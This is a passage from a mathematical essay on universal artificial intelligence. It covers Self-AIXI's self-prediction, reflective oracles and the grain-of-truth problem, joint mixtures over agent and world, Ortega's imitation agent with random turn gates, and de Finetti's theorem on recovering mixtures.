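This can change as ζ learns. The action with the highest Q is at least as good as the average action that ζ predicts. After enough of these choices, ζ predicts that the agent will keep making them, so Q is already computed with a well-chosen next action. Maximising over the current action then amounts to planning two steps ahead, later three, and so on. In the example, let q be the probability that ζ assigns to the better second pull after a first pull of R. Then Q(R) = 4/5 + q/2, which exceeds the 6/5 from pulling L twice once q is above 4/5.

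When the agent evaluates pulling L, it can be defined to first update ζ as if it had already done so. If ζ is an equal mixture of "always L" and "always R", the update makes a second pull of L certain, and Q(L) is 6/5. Without the update, Q(L) is 23/20. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, note that a formula in the original paper omits the update, probably by mistake. They say that omitting it would make Self-AIXI a one-step causal decision theorist, while including it makes Self-AIXI an evidential one. Even with the update, the action is evidence only about the agent's policy.

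Catt and colleagues also compared approximations of Self-AIXI and AIXI, both of which used context tree weighting and Monte Carlo tree search. The self-predicting agent did better in three environments and equally well in the other two.

### When self-prediction matches planning

Catt and colleagues' main theorem is that the expected gap between the best value under ξ and Self-AIXI's value goes to zero over the histories that Self-AIXI produces. The theorem requires the agent's own policy to be in the class that ζ mixes over and to be "sensible off-policy".

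The first condition ensures that ζ learns to predict the agent, by the same dominance argument that shows ξ learns the environment. As ζ's predictions approach the agent's real behaviour, the gain from choosing the best action instead of following ζ shrinks to zero. But a small one-step gain doesn't by itself mean that the policy is nearly optimal, because ζ may incorrectly predict what the agent would do after an action the agent never takes.

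The second condition is meant to rule this out. Call the difference between the best possible value and ζ's value the shortfall. On average, the largest expected shortfall after any available action may exceed the shortfall after the agent's usual actions by at most a factor 1 + α, where (1 + α)γ is less than 1 and γ is the discount factor per turn. If the expected one-step gain stays below β, the expected shortfall then stays below

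β / (1 − γ(1 + α)).

With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.05, this is about 18β.

The two-pull game shows how the condition can fail. Suppose the agent plays it repeatedly, with a new R each time, and counts only the rewards of the current game. It keeps starting with L, and ζ comes to predict L after L. But the agent never sees what it does after R, so ζ may keep predicting a coin toss between L and R for the second pull. After R, the best second pull wins with probability 4/5 and a coin toss with probability 11/20, a shortfall of 1/4. The shortfall after L is almost zero. Q(R) then stays at 21/20, and the agent never tries R first.

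In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth (2025) gives a similar example, which he credits to a commentator called Diffractor. An agent that swims well wants to reach another island, but it would rather stay put than drown. Once in the water, it could swim or let itself sink. If it isn't sure it will choose to swim, it may never jump in and find out. Wyeth objects that the off-policy condition "essentially assumes the conclusion". He sketched a replacement theorem, in which an agent that strongly expects to keep choosing in this way is nearly optimal, but he has since marked the proof as broken. The proof has the same gap, because the agent can underestimate the value of actions it doesn't take.

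Catt and colleagues conjectured that their condition holds except in exotic cases. Meulemans and colleagues show that it fails for Solomonoff mixtures, the universal mixtures the theory was built for. They can drop the condition if the agent plans further ahead over time, but this requires the planning that Self-AIXI was meant to avoid. Kim and Lee instead make Self-AIXI occasionally take a random action, and prove that its value eventually comes within ε of the best attainable. In the two-pull game, the agent would learn from random first pulls of R that it nearly always chooses well afterwards, which would raise q above 4/5.

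Planning would also remove the problem, because a planner assumes it will later act as planned. But that assumption can be wrong. Wyeth describes a robot cleaning up a nuclear site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its hardware and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep returning to such a room, planning to behave properly, because it never learns to predict its own actions. An agent with a self-model can learn that its actions go wrong there, but the same ability means it may also distrust itself without good reason.

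### The grain of truth

The first condition, that ζ's class contains the agent's own policy, is hard to meet because the policy depends on the class. Adding the missing policy to the class changes ζ, and with it the values that the agent maximises. The agent may then have a new policy that is also missing from the class. Taking all computable policies doesn't help, since an agent that maximises over such a mixture is generally not computable itself. Catt and colleagues left the choice of class to future work.

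Game theorists have known this difficulty since 1993 as the grain-of-truth problem. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied repeated games in which players learn each other's strategies by Bayes' rule and play a best response to their beliefs. They proved that if each player gives some positive probability, a grain of truth, to what the others really do, the players come to predict each other and approach a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

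A small class of strategies can contain a best response for a player who is unsure which member of the class the opponent uses. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, one such class consists of the strategies that cooperate until some round t or until the other player defects, whichever comes first, and then defect forever. Rich classes with this property are much harder to find, and John Nachbar and others proved that several natural sets of requirements for such a class are impossible to satisfy.

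Wyeth and colleagues construct a class that contains every computable policy and the best responses to beliefs over the class. Its members are programs that can use random bits and query a *reflective oracle*, which Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015. A query consists of a program, an input, an output symbol and a number p. The oracle returns 1 if the program outputs that symbol with probability above p, and 0 if with probability below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may return either answer at random. The program in the query may also query the oracle.

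The random answers prevent a contradiction. For example, a program might query the oracle about whether it will itself output L with probability above 1/2, then output R if the answer is yes and L if it is no. A definite yes or no would be wrong. If the oracle answers by a fair coin toss, the program outputs L with probability exactly 1/2, which is the case where the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

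A program can estimate any other program's probabilities by asking the oracle whether each one is above 1/2, then above 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer, and so on. If a program sometimes runs forever, the oracle assigns the missing probability to the possible outputs, so every program in the class defines a complete policy.

To choose between L and R, Self-AIXI uses a program that outputs L with probability

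1/2 × [1 + Q(L) − Q(R)],

with values scaled to lie between 0 and 1. In the two-pull game with a coin-tossing ζ, the scaled values are 0.575 and 0.525, so this probability is 0.525. The agent asks the oracle whether it is above 1/2, gets a yes and pulls L. When two actions tie, the oracle may answer at random, but then either choice is equally good.

The agent's choice is therefore itself the output of a program with access to the oracle. Wyeth and colleagues prove that the class contains a mixture-like policy ζ that dominates every member, and that Self-AIXI's policy for this ζ and a suitable ξ is in the class too. (Nachbar's results don't apply, because they assume that for every randomising policy the class has a deterministic one that sticks to actions the first is reasonably likely to take. The oracle's random answers make policies possible for which there is no such counterpart.)

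This shows that Self-AIXI can have consistent beliefs about itself, but not that it converges to AIXI, because Wyeth and colleagues leave the off-policy condition aside. The construction also isn't practical, although some reflective oracles are computable in the limit. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify assuming that several independent players share one oracle, but the assumption is easier to accept for a single agent predicting itself.

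### One mixture over universes

Meulemans and colleagues call each of their hypotheses a universe. A universe λ gives probabilities to the agent's next action as well as to the next observation, so it describes the agent and its surroundings together. The agent's predictions come from a mixture ρ over universes, and it updates the weights twice in each turn:

w(λ | ha) = w(λ | h) × λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h),

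w(λ | hao) = w(λ | ha) × λ(o | ha) / ρ(o | ha).

The first update conditions on the agent's own action. An action can therefore affect the forecast in two ways. It may change what happens within each universe, and it also changes which universe the agent thinks it is in.

To derive the agent's choices from ρ, Meulemans and colleagues use ρ(o | ha) as if it described an environment and look for the policy with the highest expected reward in it. This is the sequential form of evidential decision theory that Everitt, Leike and Hutter studied. Meulemans and colleagues also describe a causal alternative, which updates the weights on observations alone, as Ortega's rule does. They chose the evidential version because it allows new kinds of cooperation and because it resembles today's sequence models, which estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily support interventions. The second reason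 justifies studying such agents, but it doesn't show that they reason well. Ortega and colleagues traced self-delusion to that same feature of sequence models.

In the lever example, the joint mixture can pair each world with a policy that pulls that world's better lever with probability 0.9. Suppose the agent cares only about its next reward and has pulled L once and lost. The table gives its forecasts for the next pull and those of an agent that keeps the same two worlds and two policies in separate mixtures.

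| Mixture | Chance that L wins, if pulled | Chance that R wins, if pulled | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 3/8 | 5/8 | R |
| Joint | 41/56 (about 0.73) | 5/8 | L |

The joint agent returns to the lever that has just lost because pulling it would be evidence that the agent is in a better world.

Separate mixtures are a special case of joint ones. If the prior weight of every universe is the product of a weight for its policy and a weight for its environment, Meulemans and colleagues prove that the joint agent behaves exactly like one with separate mixtures. They measure the departure from this case by

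log [w(λ) / (w(π) w(ν))],

where π and ν are the policy and environment of λ. In the lever prior, each universe has weight 1/2, and so do its policy and its environment separately, so the measure is log₂ 2, or 1 bit.

This bit is also the possible gain in prediction. If one of the two universes generates the history, the joint mixture's total relative entropy is at most 1 bit, while the bound for separate mixtures is 2 bits. Averaged over the prior, the joint mixture never predicts worse than the separate mixtures. But the comparison assumes that a universe in the mixture generates both the agent's actions and its observations. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that changing how the agent chooses also changes the true universe. An agent that chooses levers by maximising ρ doesn't pull the better lever nine times in ten, so neither lever universe describes it.

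The joint mixture has its own grain-of-truth problem, since the true universe contains the agent. Marcus Hutter and Cole Wyeth earlier found that, without an oracle, a joint mixture's predictions can fail to converge after sufficiently unfortunate actions. Meulemans and colleagues extend reflective oracles to universes and propose a new oracle that answers questions about the mixture ρ. The new oracle leaves out the probability that a program never produces output, whereas a reflective oracle would redistribute it arbitrarily. With the new oracle, however, all agents must share one prior and can plan only a limited number of steps ahead.

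With a reflective oracle, the choice between joint and separate mixtures may matter less than it seems. Wyeth shows that each mixture then gives every history at least a fixed fraction of the probability the other gives it. He concludes that the difference is "epistemic but not ontological", in effect a difference in prior bias that experience can override. His argument covers what the agents learn to predict about the histories they actually produce. Their forecasts for an action they seldom take can still differ, and these forecasts affect whether they take it.

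### Playing against a copy

Conditioning on one's own action makes the most sense when other agents reason in the same way. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent plays against an exact copy of itself. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. A causal agent holds the other player's choice fixed and finds that defecting always adds 1, so it defects. Its copy does the same, and each gets 1. An evidential agent that knows about the copy compares 2 for cooperating with 1 for defecting, so it cooperates.

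Meulemans and colleagues also consider agents that don't know they are copies. Each gives prior weight α to universes in which both players have the same policy, and 1 − α to universes in which the two policies are independent draws from the same prior. The game repeats, but the agents care only about the current round. Let p be the current weight of the copy hypothesis and c the chance that an independent opponent cooperates. The expected rewards are

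cooperate: 2p + 2(1 − p)c,

defect: p + (1 − p)(1 + 2c).

The difference is 2p − 1, so the agent cooperates when p is above 1/2.

Two copies with a low α start by defecting. If m is the prior probability that a randomly drawn policy would have defected in every round so far, the copy hypothesis gives this history probability m and the independent hypothesis gives it m². The weight of the copy hypothesis is then

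p = α / (α + (1 − α)m).

Matching moves make m smaller and p larger. With α = 1/10, the agents switch to cooperation once m is below 1/9 and cooperate from then on. But m can't fall below the prior probability of a policy that always defects against a defector. If that prior is 1/20, agents with α below 1/21 defect forever.

The copies' choices are dependent because one algorithm produces both. A causal theorist can correctly reply that one copy's choice still has no effect on the other's, and that defecting against a given opponent yields 1 more than cooperating, which is why cooperation is not a Nash equilibrium here. Even so, the two causal agents predictably end up with half of what the evidential agents get.

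The evidential agent doesn't risk much in this game either. Suppose an agent with α = 1/10 meets an opponent that always defects. Because their moves match, the agent eventually concludes that it has met a copy, and it cooperates. The opponent defects, so the agent gets one point less than it would have by defecting. This rules out the copy hypothesis, and the agent defects from then on.

An agent with separate mixtures can reach the same cooperation if its class includes an environment that repeats the agent's move. With weight α on this environment, the threshold is the same. The agent then cooperates because it falsely believes that its move causes the other player's. Meulemans and colleagues consider a large α easier to justify in the joint mixture, since describing two identical agents takes about half as many bits as describing two different ones. They prove that a Solomonoff prior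 over universes always links policies to environments to some degree. However, a program that repeats its input is also very short, so a prior that favours simple environments would give it considerable weight.

### When the choice was arbitrary

The lever agent does not face a copy of itself, and nothing in its construction ensures that worlds and policies are linked. Its initial forecasts for the two levers are equal, so it picks one arbitrarily. In the prisoner's dilemma, the opponent's next move can refute the copy hypothesis outright, but the lever agent treats a single loss as weaker evidence than its own arbitrary first pull.

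An agent that starts with L in world 2 is therefore likely to keep pulling it. One possible explanation is the missing grain of truth, since the mixture contains no universe in which an agent always pulls L in world 2. Suppose the designer adds this universe and its mirror image (always R in world 1) with weight 1/100 each, leaving the two original universes with 49/100 each. After 20 pulls of L with 15 losses, the added universe outweighs the original world-1 universe by about 10,000 to 1. The agent now correctly predicts that L wins a quarter of the time.

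Its forecast for R is still wrong. The added universe assigns probability zero to pulling R, so the agent's forecast for R depends only on the two original universes. The agent treats its 20 pulls of L as overwhelming evidence for world 1, where R wins only a quarter of the time. It therefore sees no reason to switch to R, even though R actually wins three-quarters of the time.

Meulemans and colleagues prove more generally that groups of their agents converge to a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent plays a best response to its beliefs and nothing it observes contradicts them. If agents have private observations, the equilibrium must also allow for correlations between those observations. But if rewards are uncertain, any set of deterministic policies is such an equilibrium for some beliefs, because an agent can have false beliefs about every action it doesn't take. The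 same holds for agents with separate mixtures, as the result on AIXI's dogmatic priors already showed. Meulemans and colleagues suggest adding exploration, for example by Thompson sampling, and leave its design for joint mixtures to future work.

A broader prior can also help. Suppose the prior gives weight 1/1000 to a universe in which the agent is in world 2 and pulls L twenty times, then R. When the agent considers R after its twenty pulls, this universe outweighs the original world-1 universe by about 10,000 to 1, and the forecast for R rises to nearly 3/4. A universal class contains many such universes, but it also contains the misleading pairings, and the prior determines how much evidence the agent needs to overcome them.

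## A universal mixture over whole interactions

In the lever mixture, the designer pairs each world in advance with the policy that suits it, so an agent that learns about its world also learns what to do. In *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation*, Ortega removes the need to work out these pairings. His agent uses a universal mixture of hypotheses, each of which generates complete interaction histories, including actions. The agent treats its own actions as interventions, so only the world's responses change the weights. "The world" here means everything that produces the agent's observations, which may include a teacher. The agent acts by sampling from the posterior mixture, without a utility function or planning.

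### Hypotheses that generate both sides

Each hypothesis ν is a one-step rule. For every string h of symbols written so far, it gives a probability ν(x | h) to each possible next symbol x. As in AIXI's class, these probabilities may add up to less than one, and some program must be able to approximate each of them from below. The probability of a whole string is the product of its one-step probabilities, and the universal mixture is

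M(x₁…xₙ) = Σ w(ν) ν(x₁…xₙ),

summed over all ν in the class, usually with more weight on shorter descriptions.

Defining the class through one-step rules makes it smaller than the class of all lower-semicomputable semimeasures. A program can sometimes approximate the probabilities of whole strings from below but not their ratios, the conditional probabilities. The standard universal mixture is an example, since *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) proves that its conditional probabilities are not lower semicomputable. Ortega accepts the smaller class because an intervention replaces individual one-step factors, so every hypothesis must supply them. The class still includes every world whose next-symbol probabilities a program can compute.

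A one-step rule only continues a string. The gate separates actions from observations by determining whether the agent or the environment writes next. An action is a block of symbols, which might represent a lever pull, a sentence or a call to a software tool.

While the agent is writing a block, it conditions on the symbols already written there, and it marks the block as an intervention only when the block is complete. Suppose two hypotheses have equal weight, and one would fill a two-symbol action with LL and the other with RR. If the agent writes L first, it writes L again, so it never produces LR. Once the block ends, both weights return to 1/2.

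In an aside, *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) defines a similar mixture in which only percepts change the weights. The paper's main subject is joint AIXI, a planner that counts its own actions as evidence. Joint AIXI's predictions can fail to converge even in an environment that copies each action back to the agent, if the actions follow a certain incomputable sequence. The mixture in the aside dominates AIXI's mixture over environments, so AIXI's guarantee about predictions carries over to it, up to a constant. The aside covers only predictions, whereas Ortega uses the same hypotheses to choose actions.

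### The identifiability problem

A class this broad contains every computable pairing of worlds and policies. For example, an agent might have four hypotheses that combine each lever world with "always L" or "always R", each with weight 1/4. After many pulls in world 1, the two hypotheses with world 2 have almost no weight. The other two assign the same probability to every observation, so their weights stay equal. The agent correctly predicts that L wins three-quarters of the time, but it keeps choosing each lever with probability 1/2.

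Ortega's convergence theorem for the Bayesian control rule excluded such cases through its consistency condition. In a universal class they are unavoidable.

Demonstrations may not settle what the agent itself should do, even though it observes the demonstrator's pulls and can treat them as evidence. Suppose a display reads "watch" before each demonstrated pull and "act" before each pull that the agent must make. Under one hypothesis, L follows both messages. Under another, L follows "watch" and R follows "act". No number of demonstrations can separate these hypotheses, because they differ only after "act". The agent's own pulls after "act" can't separate them either, because those pulls are interventions.

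### Hiding whose turn it is

Ortega's answer is to keep the agent from knowing whose turn it is. At certain positions in the stream, which he calls action slots, a random gate determines whether the world keeps writing or the agent must write. The agent must settle on its probabilities for the slot before it knows which will happen. Ortega (2026), in *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation (General Audience Summary)*, compares this to learning from a chef who sometimes demonstrates the next step and sometimes expects the learner to take it, at moments the learner can't predict.

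If the world fills the slot, Ortega calls the block a *third-party action*. It has the form of an action, but the agent sees it as part of an observation, so it changes the weights.

If the agent fills the slot, the *counterfactual action* is the block that the world would have written there. The world's own one-step rule, μ, continues the actual stream from the start of the slot, and the gate's rule, applied to this imagined continuation, determines where the block ends. The block is random if μ is random, and it may be longer or shorter than what the agent actually writes. The agent never sees this block, which serves only as a target against which to measure the agent's action.

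After a given history, the third-party action and the counterfactual action have the same distribution, and the gate determines only whether the agent sees a sample from it. That history contains everything the agent has done so far, including its mistakes. The target is therefore the world's next step from the present situation, which a demonstrator acting alone might never have reached.

In counterfactual teaching, which Ortega and colleagues proposed in 2021, an expert provides a training signal for the agent's own turns. The gate protocol has no such signal, so the agent has to learn what to write in its own slots from the slots that the world fills.

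### The transfer lemma

Let hᵢ be the history that the agent sees just before slot i, and let ρᵢ be the probability, given hᵢ, that the gate assigns the slot to the agent. Let Δᵢ be any non-negative quantity that hᵢ determines. Write gᵢ = 1 if the agent gets the slot and gᵢ = 0 if the world does. Since hᵢ fixes both ρᵢ and Δᵢ,

E[gᵢ Δᵢ | hᵢ] = ρᵢ Δᵢ,

E[(1 − gᵢ) Δᵢ | hᵢ] = (1 − ρᵢ) Δᵢ.

The first line equals the second multiplied by the odds, ρᵢ/(1 − ρᵢ). Averaging over histories and adding up the slots gives the transfer lemma:

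E[Σ Δᵢ over the agent's slots] = E[Σ Δᵢ ρᵢ/(1 − ρᵢ) over the world's slots].

If the odds never exceed some number r, the expected total over the agent's slots is at most r times the expected total over the world's slots. For a gate that gives the agent each slot with probability 2/3, the odds are (2/3)/(1/3) = 2. The agent then gets twice as many slots as the world on average, and the expected total of Δ over its slots is exactly twice the expected total over the world's slots.

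To turn this into a statement about behaviour, Ortega lets Δᵢ be the relative entropy between the world's distribution for the slot and the agent's:

Δᵢ = Σ μ(a | hᵢ) ln [μ(a | hᵢ) / M(a | ĥᵢ)],

summed over all possible blocks a. If M might stop without completing a block, stopping counts as one more outcome.

In the world's slots, Δᵢ is simply part of the agent's error in predicting what the world writes. By dominance, the expected relative entropy over everything the world writes is at most

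C = ln [1/w(μ)].

The rest of the world's output contributes no negative terms, so the slots alone also contribute at most C. The transfer lemma then bounds the agent's total divergence from its counterfactual targets:

E[Σ Δᵢ over the agent's slots] ≤ r × C.

The bound holds however long the interaction lasts. If the world's weight is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, as for a 100-bit description, C is about 69, and with r = 2 the total divergence is at most about 139. If the world would write one definite action in each slot, the agent is expected to write something else in at most about 139 slots. For a random target, the expected number of slots in which the agent misjudges the probability of some set of actions by more than ε is at most rC/(2ε²), or about 6,900 for ε = 0.1.

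The bound can be exact. Suppose the agent already knows that it is in world 1, and only two hypotheses remain, with equal weight. They agree about wins, but one puts L in every slot and the other puts R. The world writes L in the slots it fills. Until the world fills a slot, the agent writes L with probability 1/2, and each slot the agent fills adds ln 2 to the total. The first slot that the world fills rules out the R hypothesis. With ρ = 2/3, the agent fills two slots on average before that happens, so it pulls the wrong lever once on average, and the expected total is 2 ln 2, which equals r × C.

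### When the transfer fails

The proof applies the same Δᵢ to both results of the coin flip, so the flip must be independent of what the world is about to write, given the history. Suppose the correct lever changes at random every turn, and an instructor who can see which one it is pulls it himself when it is L and hands the slot to the agent when it is R. The agent sees only L in the demonstrations, so it learns to predict them almost perfectly, but nearly all its own pulls are wrong. Ortega describes a less extreme version, in which demonstrations mostly cover easy cases and the learner has to act mostly in hard ones.

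The guarantee can fail in a different way if cues reveal whose turn it is. In Ortega's set-up, ρᵢ may depend on anything the agent has seen, so the agent may know the odds for the next slot, though not the result. If the words "your turn" come before every slot the agent must fill and before no others, ρᵢ is 1 after those words, the odds are infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee. If the words are right 99% of the time, the odds after them are 99, and the bound weakens to 99C but still holds.

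The odds can also grow without limit when there is no cue. Suppose the agent gets slot i with probability ρᵢ = 1 − 1/(i + 1)², which gives 3/4, 8/9, 15/16 and so on. Every slot has some chance of a demonstration, but the product of all these probabilities is 1/2, so with probability 1/2 the world never fills a slot. In that case, the agent in the example with two hypotheses would go on guessing forever.

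If the odds have a fixed upper limit, demonstrations never end. For r = 2, the world must have at least a one-third chance of filling each slot, even after the agent has learned the pattern. Machine-learning systems usually train first on what others have written and only then begin to act. This amounts to setting ρ to 0 for a long time and then to 1, which the theorem doesn't cover. Ortega writes that his account fits large language models "unusually well", because the same continuation mechanism predicts text and produces behaviour. That may be a fair description of how the models work, but it doesn't mean his guarantee applies to them.

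*Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) studies a problem closely related to Ortega's, though it is not a reply to Ortega. A model learns to predict an environment from data that one policy collected, and an agent then uses the model while following another policy. For an exact or approximate mixture, the prediction error can grow by a factor of up to κ, the largest ratio, over all histories and actions, of the new policy's chance of reaching them to the old policy's. In Suwandi's simplest example, the data contain only a safe action, which gives a reward half the time. Another action would give a reward nine times in ten, but the model has no data on it and predicts one in ten. The model makes no error on its data, but an agent that plans with it forgoes 0.4 units of reward per turn.

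The limit on the odds in Ortega's theorem serves the same purpose as a finite κ. The gate flips its coin after the agent's own histories, so the world often acts in the situations where the agent often has to act. A collection of recorded demonstrations may rarely include those situations.

Suwandi also warns, citing Wyeth and Hutter, that modelling actions and responses jointly doesn't by itself provide the guarantees of a mixture over environments. Ortega's agent avoids the failure in joint AIXI by leaving its own actions out of the weights. But his theorem is about M itself, which no computer can run, so a trained model could at best approximate it. For predictions over a finite horizon, Suwandi proves that an approximation with an average excess error of η bits on its training data can have an error of order κη2ᴷ in particular environments with K-bit descriptions. For K = 20, 2ᴷ is about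 a million, so a model with a small average error can still have a large error in a rare environment.

### Matching a bad target

The proof does not require the world's continuation to be a good one. If the agent again knows it is in world 1 but the instructor always pulls R, the bound is the same, and the agent settles on R after an average of one mistaken pull of L. It then wins a quarter of the time, even though it predicts that L would win three-quarters of the time. Ortega states that his results guarantee neither high reward nor safety.

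The theorem also counts mistakes without regard to their consequences, so an agent that may make 139 of them could ruin everything with the first. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) addresses this problem for environments that never restart. Its imitator has a mixture over policies that a demonstrator might be following, and updates it only when the demonstrator acts. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any of the few highest-weighted policies gives it, and uses the remaining probability to ask the demonstrator to act instead. If there are two such policies, and they give L probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, the imitator pulls L with probability 0.6 and R with probability 0.1, and asks for help with probability 0.3.

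No masking is necessary here, because every hypothesis is about what the demonstrator would do, and the imitator always uses it to predict that. The mixture contains no hypothesis under which the demonstrator pulls L but the imitator should pull R. Ortega's gate may also make an agent act when it knows nothing, whereas this imitator asks for a demonstration when its leading hypotheses disagree, and asks less and less often as they come to agree.

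Cohen and colleagues prove that if the true policy is among the hypotheses, then with high probability it always stays among the leading ones. While it does, events that are extremely unlikely under the demonstrator remain unlikely under the imitator. This covers disasters, which Ortega's bound does not. However, the proven limit on how much the imitator asks for help is very high. With two actions and a prior weight w of 1/1000 on the true policy, the limit on the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking is more than 48 trillion. Ortega's limit on total divergence for the same prior weight and r = 2 is about 14. The two limits measure different things, but the first grows roughly with the fourth power of 1/w and the second only with its logarithm. In practice the imitator may need far less help. In a simulation with about half a million possible policies, it asked on an average of 487 out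 of 32,768 turns.

### Learning to maximise reward

Ortega treats reward maximisation as one of many patterns that the agent can learn. Suppose the world writes a prompt, u, before each action slot, and let f(a | u) be any computable rule, deterministic or random, for answering prompts. Ortega constructs a world that answers by this rule and presents every possible prompt infinitely often. A gate with a fixed ρ satisfies the theorem's conditions, so the agent's total divergence from f is at most C × ρ/(1 − ρ).

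To obtain reward maximisation, let each prompt describe a finite decision problem, including its probabilities, rewards and number of turns, and let f return an optimal policy. One prompt might describe the two lever worlds with two pulls, and the world's answer could be "start with L, stay after a win, switch after a loss". If there are infinitely many prompts, new ones keep appearing, yet the agent makes only finitely many mistakes. So it must eventually answer new problems correctly the first time it sees them, which it couldn't do by memorising old answers.

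The same construction works when different prompts call for different rules. The world's responses might maximise reward on some prompts, satisfy a safety constraint on others, and follow someone's stated comparisons on the rest. If a program can distinguish these kinds of prompt, the combined rule is computable and the bound applies. Ortega calls this preference pluralism.

This result is limited because the world must already contain a program that solves the decision problems, and must keep showing the agent some of the solutions. If the world, including the solver, has a 1,000-bit description and ρ is 2/3, the agent may give up to about 1,386 wrong answers on average, and the theorem doesn't bound when the last one occurs. AIXI needs only a reward signal. If Ortega's agent gets the same signal in world 1 but has no teacher, its choice between the levers may depend on its prior forever,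 as in the example with four hypotheses. A teacher also couldn't show it how to act exactly like AIXI, because f must be computable and AIXI's policy is not.

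## Whether behaviour reveals the mixture behind it

A belief model and a rule for updating it determine one behavioural model, except after histories that every component rules out. Ortega calls a belief model a "conceptual explanation" that gives rise to a unique behavioural model. But someone who has the complete table of an agent's next-symbol probabilities can't tell which mixture its designer started from, or whether the designer used one.

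Behaviour does not reveal which mixture is behind it. The simplest reason is that every behavioural model is a mixture with one component. A designer could write the predictions of the two-world lever mixture as a single environment model with prior weight 1. This weight never changes, so under this description the agent has no hidden fact to learn, but the model's predictions match those of the two-world mixture after every history.

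A Bayesian mixture's posterior can change with every observation without improving its predictions. For example, ten tosses of a fair coin have the same probabilities as a mixture of 1,024 fixed strings of heads and tails, each with weight 1/1,024. After three tosses, 128 strings remain, each with eight times its original weight, but half of them predict heads next, so the probability of heads is still 1/2.

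The rule of succession can also be described naturally as the uniform mixture over coins or as the urn from earlier, now called a Pólya urn after the mathematician George Pólya. The urn starts with one red and one blue ball and gains a ball of the same colour after each draw. The coin has a bias before the first toss, which the tosses gradually reveal, whereas the urn has no hidden bias, and each red draw makes later red draws more likely.

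The coin and the urn have the same probabilities for everything an onlooker sees, but they respond differently when somebody forces an outcome. If a person deliberately picks the red ball on the first draw and returns it with another red one, the urn holds two red balls and one blue, so the next draw is red with probability 2/3. If the person instead places the coin heads up by hand, the next toss still lands heads with probability 1/2.

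### What de Finetti's theorem recovers

Restricting the components can make the mixture recoverable. The best-known result of this kind is Bruno de Finetti's theorem about exchangeable sequences, whose probabilities don't depend on the order of the symbols. Draws from the Pólya urn are exchangeable. For example, "red, red, blue" has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and "blue, red, red" has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 = 1/12.

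By de Finetti's theorem, every infinite exchangeable sequence of two symbols is a mixture of coins with fixed biases, and only one prior over the biases produces it. The sequence's probabilities determine this prior because the probability of n heads in a row is the prior average of θⁿ, where θ is a coin's probability of heads, and only one prior has the right averages for all n. For example, the rule of succession gives n heads in a row the probability 1/(n + 1), which is the average of θⁿ for every n only under the uniform prior.

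The lever mixture can be recovered in the same way. If we write "1" for each observation that favours world 1 and "2" for each that favours world 2, the resulting sequence is exchangeable under the input model whatever levers the agent pulls, and the theorem gives two coins with biases 3/4 and 1/4 and equal weights. Cameron Freer and Daniel Roy proved a computable version of the theorem, in which a program for an exchangeable sequence yields a program that draws biases from the right prior.

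The theorem requires an infinite sequence. One mixture gives equal weight to two coins with biases 1/4 and 3/4. Another gives weights 1/8, 3/4 and 1/8 to three coins with biases 0, 1/2 and 1. The two mixtures agree on the probability of every sequence of up to three tosses, but four heads in a row have probability 41/256 under the first and 44/256 under the second. Since Ortega's interactions all stop at a horizon T, even exchangeable behaviour may not determine the prior in his setting. Some short exchangeable sequences are not mixtures of coins. If the only possibilities are "head, tail" and "tail, head", each with probability 1/2, two heads can't occur, but any mixture of coins that sometimes gives a head must also give two heads some probability.

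Exchangeability is also a strong assumption for an agent, because the order of its actions usually affects how its environment responds. Persi Diaconis and David Freedman extended de Finetti's theorem to certain sequences that are mixtures of Markov chains, but interaction histories in general don't have this structure.

Even where it applies, the theorem doesn't show that the recovered parameter existed from the start. It also gives a uniform prior for the Pólya urn, but there θ is the long-run share of red draws, which nobody fixed in advance and which the early draws largely determine. De Finetti himself held that objective probabilities don't exist, and his theorem explains why someone who agrees with him can still calculate as if a coin had an unknown objective probability.

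### Programs and semimeasures

Universal priors can also be described in more than one way. Both constructions of AIXI's mixture, the weighted sum over semimeasures and the universal machine fed with random bits, also work for strings of bits without actions. In *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) proved that in this setting the two constructions define exactly the same class of priors, not just priors that agree up to constant factors, if the value for the empty string is ignored.

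In one direction, the proof uses the way a universal machine reads its input. Each program starts with a codeword that names some machine i, and the remaining bits are the input for that machine. Random bits spell out a codeword of length ℓᵢ with probability 2^(−ℓᵢ), so the probability M(x) that the universal machine's output begins with x is

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓᵢ) λᵢ(x),

where λᵢ(x) is the probability that machine i, fed random bits, produces output beginning with x. Every semimeasure in the class is λᵢ for some i, so this sum is a universal mixture.

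In the other direction, one can build a machine from the mixture's weights. A weight of 3/8, for instance, is 1/4 + 1/8, so the corresponding semimeasure gets one codeword of two bits and another of three. Because the weights sum to at most one, the codewords can be chosen so that none is the beginning of another.

Wood and colleagues also considered a third definition, which requires only that a lower semicomputable semimeasure dominate all the others. This class is strictly larger than the class of universal mixtures. A universal machine can run any program and stop it after a given number of bits, so a universal mixture always gives some probability to the string ending at each point. One can alter a dominant semimeasure so that the first bit is 0 or 1 with probability exactly 1/2 each, which leaves no probability for the string ending before the first bit. The altered version still dominates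 all lower semicomputable semimeasures, but it is not a universal mixture. Since the convergence proof needs only dominance, a predictor can have the universal guarantee without being a universal mixture.

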